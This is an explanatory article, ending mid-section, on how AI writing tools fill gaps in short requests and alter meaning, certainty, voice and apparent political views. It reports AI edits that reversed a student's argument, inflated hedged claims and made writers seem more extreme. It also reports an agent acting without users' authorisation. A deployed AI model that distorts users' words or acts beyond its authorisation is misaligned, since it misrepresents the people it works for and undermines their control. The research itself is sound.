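# Keeping the user's intent in charge when AI does most of the work

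## What it means for an AI to carry out a person's intent

People now hand whole pieces of work to AI systems by describing the result they want in a sentence or two. A large language model (software that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce more of it) then writes the essay, program or web page. The description rarely specifies every detail, so the model fills in the rest. Researchers in human–computer interaction and in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, study how closely the finished work matches what the person wanted and how to tell.

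A short request leaves many choices to whoever carries it out. If a shop owner types, "Make a short web page for my bakery," the builder has to choose the headline, opening picture, colours, typefaces, section order, length, tone and language. The builder also has to decide which products to feature and whether to include prices, opening hours, allergens, a map, an order form, social media links, the shop's history or praise from customers. Other choices include how the page looks on a phone, what to put where a fact is missing, and whether to publish the page or hand it over as a draft. Many of these are matters of taste, but the opening hours depend on facts that only the owner has, and whether to publish depends on what the owner has permitted.

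*Intent* means what a person wants from a task, including purposes and limits that the person has not put into words. This is broader than the usage in philosophy. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) summarises Michael Bratman's account, in which an intention is a commitment that constrains a person's later deliberation. Intent in the broader sense covers wants of very different depth. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) distinguishes immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. The bakery owner may want the page finished today, hope that it brings in Saturday orders, think of the shop as traditional, and dislike untrue claims. A page that meets the first two wants can still fail the third by making an old family shop look like a software company.

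A request is *underspecified* when several different results would satisfy it and the person wants only some of them. A *default* is the choice a model makes when nothing in the request or its context settles it. Without defaults, a bakery owner would have to answer many questions to get one web page. Defaults are also recognisable. The page for Anthropic's *Frontend Design*, an add-on for the company's Claude models, lists generic system fonts, purple gradients and cookie-cutter components as patterns it avoids. The add-on's instructions, which appear in skills.sh's *frontend-design* listing, describe a big number with a small label, supporting statistics and a gradient accent as the "default treatment" for the top of a page, which few bakers would ask for.

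*Delegation* is handing over a task along with some authority over how to do it. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) regard that authority as unavoidable because people delegate in short, high-level instructions, and the software must interpret them, plan the work and decide what to report back. The authority matters more with an *agent*, an AI system that plans and takes actions over many steps on a person's behalf, because it might register a web address for the bakery and put the page online. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) includes responsibility, accountability, boundaries and clarity of intent in its definition of delegation. Ferreira describes the authority as a mandate that the principal, the person the agent acts for, can revoke.

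*Endorsement* is a person's approval of a result after seeing it. People may endorse something other than what they originally wanted, and they may endorse a result without approving of how it was produced. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of 20 students using a general-purpose agent, participants generally rated the agent's work as successful but regretted that it had acted without their authorisation.

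### Three kinds of departure, and a test for each

A result can depart from intent because the model breaks a stated instruction, as when the owner writes "no prices" and the page shows prices. A stranger or a short computer program can detect this with only the instruction and the page. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, ran such checks with scripts and with a language model whose judgments matched human ones 95.6% of the time on average. As they increased the number of requirements in a prompt from one to nineteen, models followed each requirement less well, with drops of up to 19%. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may well handle longer lists. Still, an owner who tries to prevent every bad default by writing everything down takes on some risk that the model will break some of those instructions.

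An AI can also depart from a person's intent by following every word of the request but filling a gap with a default the person would not have chosen. To catch this, a checker has to know something the request leaves out. Yang and colleagues studied the problem by deliberately leaving requirements out of prompts. They collected 60 plausible requirements, twenty for each of three tasks (explaining code, advising travellers and describing products). Each prompt stated ten of its task's twenty requirements, and they measured how often the output met the stated and the unstated ones. Accuracy on a requirement fell by 22.6% on average when the prompt left it out. In 41.1% of cases, however, the models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time.

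Models reliably guessed 70.7% of requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% of conditional ones, which apply in particular circumstances, such as a warning about the weather. The bakery's owner can therefore more safely leave out a request for a tidy layout than one for a notice that the shop closes in August. Defaults also change when a developer updates the model, so an owner who has learned what a model does unprompted may have to learn it again. Between two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, outputs became 48% less likely to be easy to skim when the prompt did not ask for this. Across the updates that Yang and colleagues examined, large regressions were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones.

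These requirements were plausible ones that at least one of three annotators thought important, not the wishes of a particular person, so the experiment measures whether models guess what people commonly want. *iPrefBench* (2026), a set of test tasks for agents that operate a phone, comes closer to individual intent. Each task leaves out details that depend on the user, and the benchmark classifies these details by how an agent can find them. The agent can infer some from consistent evidence in the user's past activity, but it can learn others, such as the context of the present occasion, only by asking. The bakery's old newsletters might show that the owner always lists allergens, but not that the owner wants a page this week because a rival has opened across the street. A good test has to penalise an agent both for asking needlessly about allergens and for guessing wrongly why the owner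 wants the page now.

In the remaining kind of departure, the AI's suggestion changes what the person wants, so the finished work matches their wishes. The owner had not thought of a loyalty scheme, sees one in the draft, and now wants it. To detect this influence, a researcher has to record what people want beforehand, randomly assign some of them to see the suggestion, and ask everyone again afterwards. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) used this design on a different question, whether people would rather discuss personal matters with a human or an AI. After a month of daily conversations with an AI about personal topics, the share who preferred a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3%. Among people assigned to non-personal topics, it fell from 83.1% to 81.6%. Without that comparison group, a sceptic could attribute the first group's fall to the passage of time or the novelty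 of daily AI use.

It is harder to say whether such a shift departs from the user's intent, because people often don't have settled preferences for the AI to respect. *AcCoRD* (2026), another set of tests for agents, includes preferences that users cannot state and only recognise once the agent shows them relevant information. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) go further and argue that agents should help people form preferences by teaching them about the choice. None of the five leading models in their simulated shopping task exceeded 56% accuracy after five turns, mostly because the conversation taught the simulated user so little. A baker who changes their mind after learning from a draft that customers look for allergen information has a good reason to do so.

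Asking people what they want can also influence their answers. Kanwal and Tran review decades of research in which the preferences people expressed changed with the framing of a question, or with whether they rated or priced an option. A randomised comparison can show that a suggestion changed someone's preference, but judging whether the change was bad requires a further standard. Theirs seems a reasonable start. It requires that the new preference rest on accurate information, be free of manipulation, and be one the person would endorse on reflection.

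### What to measure a result against

All of these tests need some record of what the person wanted. Studies mostly use one of three: a version the person made without AI, the preferences the person states, or the person's approval of the finished result. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) used all three on the same people and got conflicting answers. In its main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs of political opinion and then received AI versions to edit. The AI versions made the writers seem more extreme than their own paragraphs did, by a little over 4 points on a 100-point scale. This went against the writers' stated preferences, as they rated the acceptability of seeming more extreme at 35 out of 100. Yet the AI versions did well on approval, with writers preferring them to their own paragraphs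 in 63% of cases.

The person's own version is valuable for comparison because no AI has touched it, but it also reflects the person's limitations. When writers preferred the AI paragraph, about half the time they said it expressed their opinion better than their own had. Some changes therefore bring the text closer to what the writer meant, at least in the writer's view, and others, such as greater clarity, are also welcome. The comparison shows what changed but not whether the change matters. It also requires the person to do the work first. That is natural when the task is editing an essay, but it defeats the purpose when the task is building a web page, for which our baker could offer at most an old flyer as the original.

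Stated preferences are easier to collect than observed ones, but people can be wrong about what drives their choices. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) had 50 people choose repeatedly between pairs of imaginary emails, saying which they would rather have an AI draft. Asked afterwards, participants ranked urgency as the most important factor. But urgency had no effect on their choices, while the effort of composing the email had a strong effect. Rules based on the stated rankings predicted 57.7% of choices, compared with 58.9% for rules that weighted all factors equally and 61.3% for rules based on observed behaviour. Lai and colleagues call the mismatch between rankings and choices a complete inversion, which seems too strong because the average ranks for urgency and effort were close (2.06 and 2.18 out of 4). The study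 also concerns when people want help, and they may know better what they want the help to produce. Even so, it is a reason to distrust a questionnaire that nobody has checked against people's actual choices.

A user's approval is the easiest standard to meet by accident, though it looks like the most natural one because people are the authority on their own wishes. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI answers and then, on some trials, showed them the rejected answer as though they had picked it. They failed to notice 91% of the swaps, and many went on to justify a choice they had not made. The answers were unfamiliar texts, and participants had no stake in the subjects. In earlier experiments on moral and political attitudes, which Wu cites, people caught a third to a half of the swaps as they happened. A baker would surely notice the wrong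 shop name on the page but might miss a change of tone.

The timing of approval matters too. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with Claude. Conversations with a marked potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions received more approval than average. Approval was well below average where the transcript indicated that users had already acted against their own values on the AI's advice. Some of these users had sent messages drafted by the AI and wrote afterwards that "it wasn't me". The low approval is partly a product of the method, because expressions of regret helped to identify those conversations. The contrast still suggests that approval given before the consequences arrive is weak evidence of intent. For most purposes, the best available check seems to be a statement of what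 the person wants, taken before the AI has produced anything, along with a comparison with the person's own work where any exists.

### Where defaults come from

A language model acquires its defaults in at least two stages. It first learns from a very large body of text to assign a probability to each possible continuation. If bakery pages in that text often open with "Freshly baked every day", the phrase gets a high probability. Developers then ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a second model on those comparisons to score answers, and tune the language model towards high-scoring ones. A penalty keeps the tuned model close to the original. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that without this penalty, training can collapse onto a narrow set of answers that exploit errors in the scoring.

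In its standard form the tuning seeks the probabilities that maximise the average score minus β times the distance from the original model, where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. At the best solution, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot help. This requires the score minus β times the logarithm of (new probability ÷ original probability) to be equal for every answer. Solving for the new probability gives

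π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here x is the request, y is a possible answer, π₀ is the answer's original probability, r is its score (the reward), and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The tuned probability is proportional to the original probability times exp(reward/β). *EXACT* (2026) gives the full derivation and credits the result to Rafailov and colleagues (2023).

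Suppose the original model gives two headlines for the bakery equal probability, the reward for one is 0.5 higher, and β is 0.25. The constant Z cancels when we divide one probability by the other, so the odds in favor of the higher-scoring headline are exp(0.5/0.25) = exp(2), or about 7.4 to 1. When the tuned model produces one of these two headlines, it therefore produces the higher-scoring one 88% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual way of turning comparisons into scores, a gap of 0.5 means that about 62% of raters preferred that headline. Tuning amplifies this majority, so the headline that the other 38% preferred appears in only 12% of these cases.

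A smaller β makes the habit stronger. At a β of 0.1, the same gap in reward gives odds of 148 to 1. Repeated tuning has a similar effect, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). If each round starts from the last tuned model and uses the same rewards, the ideal result after k rounds is the same as after a single round with β/k. Two rounds would raise the bakery odds to about 55 to 1.

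Raters' tastes also reinforce what was already common in the training text. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. The raters tended to score the more typical answer, meaning the one more probable under an untuned model, as more helpful. If this preference enters the reward with weight α, the formula above raises the original probability to the power 1 + α/β. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.25, figures chosen for easy arithmetic, the power is 3, and a phrase that began with a 60–40 lead over its rival ends with 77–23, even if no rater thinks it is the better phrase. In the paper's example, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee gives the same pun about getting mugged each time.

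The formula describes an ideal that practical training methods only approximate, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes. Sharma and colleagues add that developers now also train on material generated from written specifications of how a model should behave. Evidence from real models mostly agrees with the ideal. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu which found that models lost variety during training on preferences but kept it during the earlier stage, when they imitate example answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) acknowledges evidence that preference training reduces variety, but finds that this narrowing is not inevitable and that some models vary more than the human data they should match.

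The reward in the formula depends on the request and the answer, but it has no term for the person who asked. For the bakery owner, this omission may be the formula's most important feature. Unless the request or its context includes the owner's tastes, the tuned model produces what raters liked on average, and those raters had never seen the shop. When thousands of owners send the same eight words, the likely result is homogenization, in which work by different people who use similar AI tools becomes more alike.

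### How small mismatches add up

Even if each default is likely to match what the user wants, the chance that all of them match can be low. Suppose the bakery page involves 20 open choices, each default matches what the owner wants 90% of the time, and the choices are independent. The chance that all 20 match is 0.9^20, or about 12%, and the average page has two mismatches. If the owner catches and corrects half of all mismatches, each choice ends up right 95% of the time, and the chance that all 20 are right rises to about 36%.

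Settling choices in advance has a similar effect. If the owner answers ten of the twenty questions beforehand and the model follows the answers, only ten defaults remain, and the chance of a full match is about 35%. With no questions and no review, each default would have to be right about 99.5% of the time for a full match to be 90% likely.

Real choices depend on one another. If a model treats a village bakery as a fashionable city one, it will get the colours, tone and photographs wrong together. For the same average accuracy, this clustering raises the chance of a perfect page above 12% but makes the bad pages worse. Mismatches also vary in severity, from a slightly wrong shade of brown, which does the owner no harm, to a wrong allergen notice that could hurt a customer. The assumption that every mismatch is equally easy to catch in review may be the most generous one, since the 73 experienced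 users whom Mittal and colleagues studied considered agents' more severe failures harder to notice.

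## Essays and messages edited by AI

Editing gives researchers a good chance to check an AI's work against a person's intent, because the person has already written a draft. Someone who asks for a grammar check usually wants the errors fixed and the argument, degree of confidence and voice kept. Any *distortion*, a systematic difference between what a person's own work conveys and what the AI-assisted version conveys, should show up when researchers compare the two texts. Two prominent studies made that comparison and reached seemingly contradictory conclusions, partly because they gave the models different instructions and measured meaning differently. One concluded that language models change what people mean even when asked only to fix grammar. The other concluded that rewriting preserves meaning but makes people's styles more alike.

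### When the model writes most of the essay

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, first studied a broader kind of help than editing. They recruited 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly chose 55 who could use OpenAI's GPT-4o mini however they liked through a chat window, while the other 45 wrote without AI. Of the 55, 28 used the model lightly or not at all. They reported that it had generated less than 40% of their text, and the chat logs supported their reports. The other 27 relied on it heavily.

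Compared with the control group, the heavy users rated their own essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with the result and found the writing about as difficult. Light users, who mostly asked for information or criticism, gave ratings close to the control group's.

A second model, GPT-4o, then classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the control group. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of control essays were neutral, about 51% of heavy users' essays would be. Abdulhai and colleagues infer that the AI-written essays fail to convey what the users thought.

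The design does not quite support that inference. The researchers randomised access to the model, but participants decided how heavily to use it. People without a firm view may have been more willing to let the model write the essay and more content with a neutral one. The researchers' questionnaire beforehand covered AI and writing habits but not money and happiness, so the heavy users' initial opinions were not recorded. One published transcript shows how hard it is to tell where the neutrality came from. The participant asked whether the topic was subjective or objective, the model answered the essay question from both perspectives, and the participant then requested a paragraph on each.

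People may take more care when their reputation is at stake. Abdulhai and colleagues tested this on peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference that forbids reviewers to generate reviews with AI. They chose about 9,000 papers with one review by a person and one that a detection program attributed to a language model. The AI reviews averaged 4.43 out of 10, against 4.13 for the human ones. The paper's abstract reports a difference of a full point, which does not match these averages. The AI reviews also listed lack of clarity as a weakness less than half as often. Because both sets of reviews covered the same papers, differences in paper quality cannot explain the gap, though the reviewers who used AI may have been more lenient anyway.

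### Revising a finished draft

A more cautious writer drafts the piece first and asks the model only to revise it. To study this, Abdulhai and colleagues took first drafts that 86 university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, arguing for or against self-driving cars. Each student had received comments from an expert and revised the essay without AI. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model, with instructions ranging from fixing the grammar to expanding the essay. They could then compare each model's revision with the student's own.

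They measured changes in meaning mainly with *embeddings*. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, and its developers train it so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list can serve as the coordinates of an arrow, and the usual way to compare two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists, and the bottom is the product of the arrows' lengths. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives 24/25, or 0.96. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. Another option is to scale both arrows to length 1 and measure the distance between their tips, which equals √(2 − 2 × similarity), or about 0.28 in this example.

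Abdulhai and colleagues plotted the essays using principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which a set of texts differs most. They kept the first two directions and drew a line from each first draft to its revision. The students' own revisions moved their essays short distances in many directions, while the models' revisions moved them further, nearly all in the same direction, into an area of the chart that none of the students' essays occupied. When asked for a general revision, the models also cut pronouns by 40 to 60% and increased adjectives by 57 to 90%, whereas students typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%.

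Edits for grammar also moved the essays, but much less, and the expert's comments explain most of this movement. In the main tests, the models received these comments along with the instruction "Revise this essay for grammar." The comments dealt with claims, evidence and reasoning as well as word choice, so following them would mean changing more than grammar. On one embedding model, the shift with the comments was 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini. Without them it was 0.012 and 0.013, about a third as large.

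The models also rewrote sentences that had nothing wrong with them. One student wrote that self-driving cars would benefit the environment because they "would be electric". In its grammar edit, GPT-5 mini made this benefit conditional on the cars being electric and added a final sentence about risks and uncertainties. The student did not write that condition, and adding it has nothing to do with grammar, even if a careful reader might prefer the new version.

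A grammar edit by Claude Haiku did more harm, because it reversed a student's argument. The student had argued that the advantages of self-driving cars do not make up for their lasting drawbacks, so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. In the edited version, the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits. The edit also removed "perhaps" and made the country unready only until it can introduce the cars efficiently. The new sentence reads smoothly but does not make sense, because it gives a point in favour of the cars as the reason America is not ready for them.

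The paper reports much larger shifts for "minimal" edits, but that label is misleading. It describes these edits as only necessary corrections, but the prompt in the appendix reads "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count." A model that rewrites the essay thoroughly has followed that prompt, so the result provides little evidence about what happens when someone asks for as few changes as possible.

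### A study that found the meaning intact

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), a preprint, reaches the opposite conclusion. Its final version appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. The study covered more than 880,000 texts, including Reddit stories, news articles, academic papers and political speeches, according to the journal's press release (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). The study used most of them to track how writing changed over time. Texts varied less in complexity after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, although the variation among academic abstracts had already been falling.

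An experiment by Sourati and colleagues provides firmer evidence about what the models do. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 academic abstracts from before the launch. They told the models either to rephrase the text or to give it the best syntax and grammar and make any other necessary revisions. When they compared the originals and rewrites using OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 embedding model, 87% of the similarity scores were above 0.95. Four people also rated how similar 20 of the rewritten Reddit texts were to the originals, giving an average of 2.97 out of 3.

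AI rewriting generally made texts more alike in complexity, though not necessarily simpler. The researchers scored each text's complexity by averaging five features, such as how often words repeat, how many words appear only once, and how far apart grammatically linked words stand. Rewriting reduced the variance of this score, or how widely scores spread around their average, by 21 to 50%, according to Nature Asia. In the preprint, the largest drop came when Llama 3 rephrased Reddit stories (0.0091 to 0.0045). But academic abstracts became more varied when the same model corrected their grammar (0.0090 to 0.0111), though this could be chance.

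Sourati and colleagues also tested what the lost variety had revealed about the writers. They trained programs to infer writers' age, gender, politics, personality and moral values from original texts, then ran them on rewritten ones. Accuracy fell by six percentage points on average but stayed above chance. Rewriting weakened some clues, including the link between pronouns and extraversion, but left others in place, such as the link between negative words and neuroticism.

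### Whether a shift in the embedding means a new claim

The two studies conflict partly because they report change on different scales. By the formula above, a similarity of 0.95 corresponds to a distance of about 0.32. When Abdulhai and colleagues had models rewrite essays at a similar length, the shifts on MiniLM, a small embedding model, ranged from about 0.23 to 0.35. The same movement can count as high similarity in one paper and a large shift in the other. This comparison is rough because the teams used different embedding models and a two-dimensional chart leaves out movement in the other dimensions. But a chart of essays on a single topic does magnify differences, since the essays all start close together. Grammar edits without the expert's comments produced shifts of only 0.039 and 0.051 on MiniLM, which would correspond to a similarity of about 0.999 if the chart captured all the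 movement.

The requests also differed. Sourati and colleagues asked for a polish or a paraphrase, while Abdulhai and colleagues passed on an expert's criticism and sometimes asked for new material. A person who sent the latter instructions would therefore expect part of the larger shift.

We can't tell from either number whether the author's claim changed. *Focus On Facts* (2026) points out that semantic similarity models encode style and content in the same representation. If an AI replaces plain words with formal ones in every essay, the essays will tend to move in the same direction, even when they take opposite sides. Abdulhai and colleagues interpret the common direction as a move towards support for self-driving cars. Their examples show that this happened in some essays, but a shared change of style could also produce a common direction.

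The amount of new wording can be a misleading guide to how much an essay's position has changed. One student's first draft was wary of self-driving cars. When revising it after the expert's comments, the student kept many sentences word for word but now argued that society should not popularise the cars, adding that they would destroy jobs and make travellers less mindful. GPT-5 mini's grammar edit of the same draft reworded nearly every sentence but stayed closer to the original position.

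An embedding can also change very little when the claim changes. Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, tested MiniLM's sensitivity to word order by using it to identify who wrote each text, then shuffling the words at random. Accuracy fell only from 38.5% to 36.0%. A measure this insensitive to word order may barely reflect the swap of benefits and drawbacks in Claude Haiku's edit. *MindCopilot* (2026) gives the example of deleting the hedge "some studies suggest" from the start of a sentence, which turns a qualified claim into a plain assertion but leaves the similarity score high. Better training can help. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports that fine-tuning embedding models on examples of negation and hedging drastically improved their results on negation tests.

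The human ratings in the study by Sourati and colleagues do not fill this gap, because the top mark allowed minor differences in information, and a rewrite that dropped a "may" could still receive it. One of the sample texts in the preprint contains a small change of meaning. In a Reddit story, a narrator strapped to a chair says "tired fighting my way out", surely a slip for "tried". The grammar rewrite says the narrator "tiredly fought" against the straps. This does no harm in a story, but the same kind of mistake could matter in a witness statement.

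The two studies are compatible if models usually keep a text's topic and main points, replace much of its wording, and occasionally alter a claim in a way that neither team's main measure can reliably detect. To find out how often claims change, researchers have to compare those in the original text with those in the edited version.

### How sure the author sounds

The strength of a claim is a good place to look, because an edit can change it without touching the subject or breaking any rule of grammar. Here is an invented example from a bakery's newsletter:

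> Before: Some customers tell us that our sourdough may be easier to digest.
>
> After: Our customers find our sourdough easier to digest.

The second sentence is shorter and more fluent. But it changes "some customers" to customers in general and drops "may be", so the bakery now makes a health claim its owner had avoided.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often AI paraphrases change the certainty of a text. They asked five models to paraphrase 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. A sixth model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged which text in each pair expressed more certainty, without being told which was the original. Paraphrasing changed the certainty of the scientific findings in 37.5% of cases with GPT-5.4 nano, the most faithful of the five, and in 64% with Llama 3.3 70B. When asked to report the findings as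 *The New York Times* might, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 changed the certainty in about 75% of cases. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it.

These rates count slight changes along with clear ones, and people find such changes hard to judge. When 129 annotators compared 240 of the pairs, their agreement was low (0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). GPT-5.4 mini's judgments matched the annotators' consensus better than the average annotator's did, so it is a reasonable substitute for a person, but its judgments are still imprecise. The models tested were small or older, and stronger models may do better. Human intermediaries have the same tendency. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research in which about 30% of scientific findings became inflated on their way through the media.

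When a text is edited repeatedly, errors in one direction are worse than random ones because they can accumulate. In the radiology reports, Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Prompts that told the models to preserve certainty reduced the distortion but did not remove it. Models also make the opposite error. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), a common failure was that the rewriting model added a hedge to a number, changing "30%" to "roughly 30%". Writers can look for both errors by checking the hedges, numbers and comparisons in an edited text against the original, since changing one or two words there can change a claim.

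### Losing a voice and trying to get it back

A text can keep every claim and still stop sounding like its author. Malik and Awan measured this by testing whether a program could still identify who had written a message after an AI rewrote it. They used personal blogs by 50 authors, emails by 20 employees of the energy company Enron, and news articles by 25 Reuters journalists, all from before generative AI. For each collection, they trained two programs to recognise the authors. One used sequences of characters and words, and the other was LUAR, a neural network that represents an author's style as an embedding. A small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, then rewrote messages that the programs had not been trained on.

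Rewriting the texts for clarity and professionalism lowered LUAR's accuracy at identifying their authors by 66.5 percentage points on the blogs, from 81.5% to 15%, and by 52.5 points on the emails. Random guessing would score 2% on the blogs. Accuracy hardly changed on the news articles, apparently because each journalist covered a fixed beat and LUAR could identify the author from the topic. Larger commercial models had much the same effect as the small one. On the blogs, GPT-4o mini lowered LUAR's accuracy by 58.5 points and Gemini Flash by 60.5.

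Correcting only grammar and spelling did far less damage, lowering the simpler program's score on the blogs by 5 points, compared with 38.5 for the full rewrite. Telling the model to preserve the author's voice protected some surface habits, but LUAR still lost most of its signal. On this evidence, a writer who wants to keep a recognisable style would do better to limit what the model may change, because asking it to imitate that style while rewriting everything does not seem to work.

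The drop is far larger than the six points that Sourati and colleagues found for personal traits, probably because the tasks differ. Picking one author out of 50 depends on many small habits, while someone's age or values may show in the subjects they write about, which survive a rewrite. Neither result shows what human readers notice. A friend may recognise the sender of an email from a shared joke that LUAR does not detect. Some writers would also welcome being harder to identify.

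Authors can try to edit their own voice back into a draft that a model has written. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) at the University of Maryland tested this on kinds of writing where people care about sounding like themselves, such as wedding vows, apologies and eulogies. Each of the 81 participants wrote two pieces alone. For four more pieces, they supplied details, received a draft of about 150 words from OpenAI's o4-mini, and spent at least two minutes making it sound like their own work. The researchers used LUAR to compare the styles.

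Editing brought the drafts 0.55 standard deviations closer to the participants' unassisted writing, and closer to their own style than to other participants'. People changed "cozy" to "comfortable" and "assistance" to "help", and one shortened a line about a spirit whose generosity knew no bounds to "an amazing man". But the edited texts were still much closer to AI writing than to the participants' own, by 1.43 standard deviations, and they resembled other people's edited drafts more than what the same person had written alone. So each writer added different personal touches to text that otherwise stayed much the same for everyone. Style can converge like this even when the writers' ideas have nothing in common.

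The participants did not notice this gap. They rated the edited drafts as just as representative of their style as the pieces they had written alone, and their ratings correlated only weakly with LUAR's scores (0.24). They may have missed traces of the model that a practised reader would see. But LUAR may also count habits that people do not consider part of their voice, in which case an edited draft could satisfy the writer's intent despite its score. The scores may also understate how much of their voice the participants recovered, because the samples of their own writing came from different tasks, and a person's style in an apology may differ from their style in a eulogy.

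When asked how they would like to write such pieces in future, 58 of the 81 chose to edit an AI draft, 20 preferred to write alone, and 3 would use the draft unchanged. Those who preferred to write alone gave more weight to the drafts' lack of originality than the others, but the two groups did not differ significantly in the importance they gave to style.

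## Political opinions written by AI and approved by their authors

People can be satisfied with an AI draft that still sounds more like the model than like them. In a wedding speech this may matter only to the speaker, but readers of political writing use the text to judge what the writer believes and how firmly, so an approved draft can still mislead them. *Measuring and mitigating persona distortions from AI writing assistance* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies. The first was the study of 1,501 British adults described earlier, in which AI paragraphs did well on approval but badly when measured against the writers' stated preferences. The other four tested whether the problem can be reduced and whether it affects what readers do.

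### How the main study worked

In June and July 2025, the researchers gave each writer three political propositions, drawn at random from a pool of 100 balanced between left-wing and right-wing views. One proposition was that the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory for everyone eligible. Writers rated their agreement with each proposition from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons as bullet points, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. They did this before seeing any AI text, unlike people who receive suggestions while composing.

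An AI model then wrote a paragraph based on the rating, the bullet points or the finished paragraph. When the model was given the finished paragraph, the researchers told it either to "rewrite" or to "improve" the text without changing its length. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 and the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT, and each writer worked with all three models and all three kinds of input. The researchers asked the writers to edit the AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion, then to choose which version they would rather use to explain that opinion to someone.

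Writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and most of their edits were small, with a median similarity of 0.96 between the original and edited texts (1 means no change). In 4,503 comparisons, they preferred the AI paragraph 63% of the time and their own about 16% of the time, and had no preference in the rest.

Next, 10,017 other people each read ten paragraphs, without being told about AI, and rated 29 attributes of the text and its writer, from clarity and anger to likely income. About ten readers rated each paragraph. Every writer had also written a paragraph alone on the same proposition, so the researchers could compare how the same person came across with and without AI. Their main comparison included only the AI paragraphs that writers had liked at least as much as their own, reasoning that few people would send the others.

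### What readers concluded about the writers

The AI paragraphs changed how writers came across to readers on all 29 attributes. On 100-point scales, writers seemed more extreme in their opinions (by 4.3 points), more confident (7.4) and slightly less open to changing their views (0.7). They also seemed more optimistic (9.5), friendlier (4.5) and less angry (3.2).

The AI versions also made writers seem more privileged. The odds that readers placed a writer in a higher education bracket were 5.3 times as high as with the writer's own paragraph, and the odds for a higher income bracket were 4.4 times as high. The odds that readers took a writer for a native English speaker were 4.1 times as high. If they had taken 80% of writers for native speakers from their own paragraphs, they would have taken about 94% for native speakers from the AI versions. Perceived race changed far less. The odds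 of seeming White were 1.1 times as high, which would raise 80% to about 81%.

The writers also became harder to tell apart, as their ratings varied less on 22 of the 29 attributes. For example, the standard deviation of perceived confidence fell from 24.1 to 20.5 points.

Giving the model more to work with reduced the changes it made. When the model saw only the writer's rating, the average change across the 20 attributes with 100-point scales was 10.2 points. Bullet points barely reduced it (9.8). With the full paragraph, it was 5.9 points for "improve" and 4.5 for "rewrite". A writer who drafts first therefore avoids about half of the change, but some remains, just as edits for grammar can shift a text's meaning. The three models barely differed, with averages between 8.3 and 8.4 points. The most likely explanation is that the three companies train their models in similar ways, on the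 judgments of raters who like confident and cheerful answers.

### Which changes the writers did not want

The researchers asked the same writers how far they agreed with statements such as "I am okay with AI writing assistance making my writing seem more relevant". Their answers varied widely with the kind of change:

| How the writer or text seems | Change with AI (points) | Writers' acceptance (0–100) |
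|---|---|---|
| Clearer | +9.0 | 80.8 |
| More informative | +22.7 | 72.5 |
| More relevant | +8.3 | 71.7 |
| More extreme politically | +4.3 | 35.0 |

Writers generally disliked the idea of AI altering their apparent political opinions, emotions or background. They were least willing to seem more extreme or less open to changing their views, and the AI paragraphs made them seem both. But the largest changes tended to be the ones they found most acceptable.

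These answers are about AI assistance in general, since nobody showed the writers how readers had perceived their own paragraphs. Someone who objects to seeming more extreme might still accept a four-point shift if it came with a much clearer argument. That could explain the writers' behaviour, but so could the simpler possibility that they never noticed the change. The second study tried to separate these two explanations.

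### Warnings and instructions

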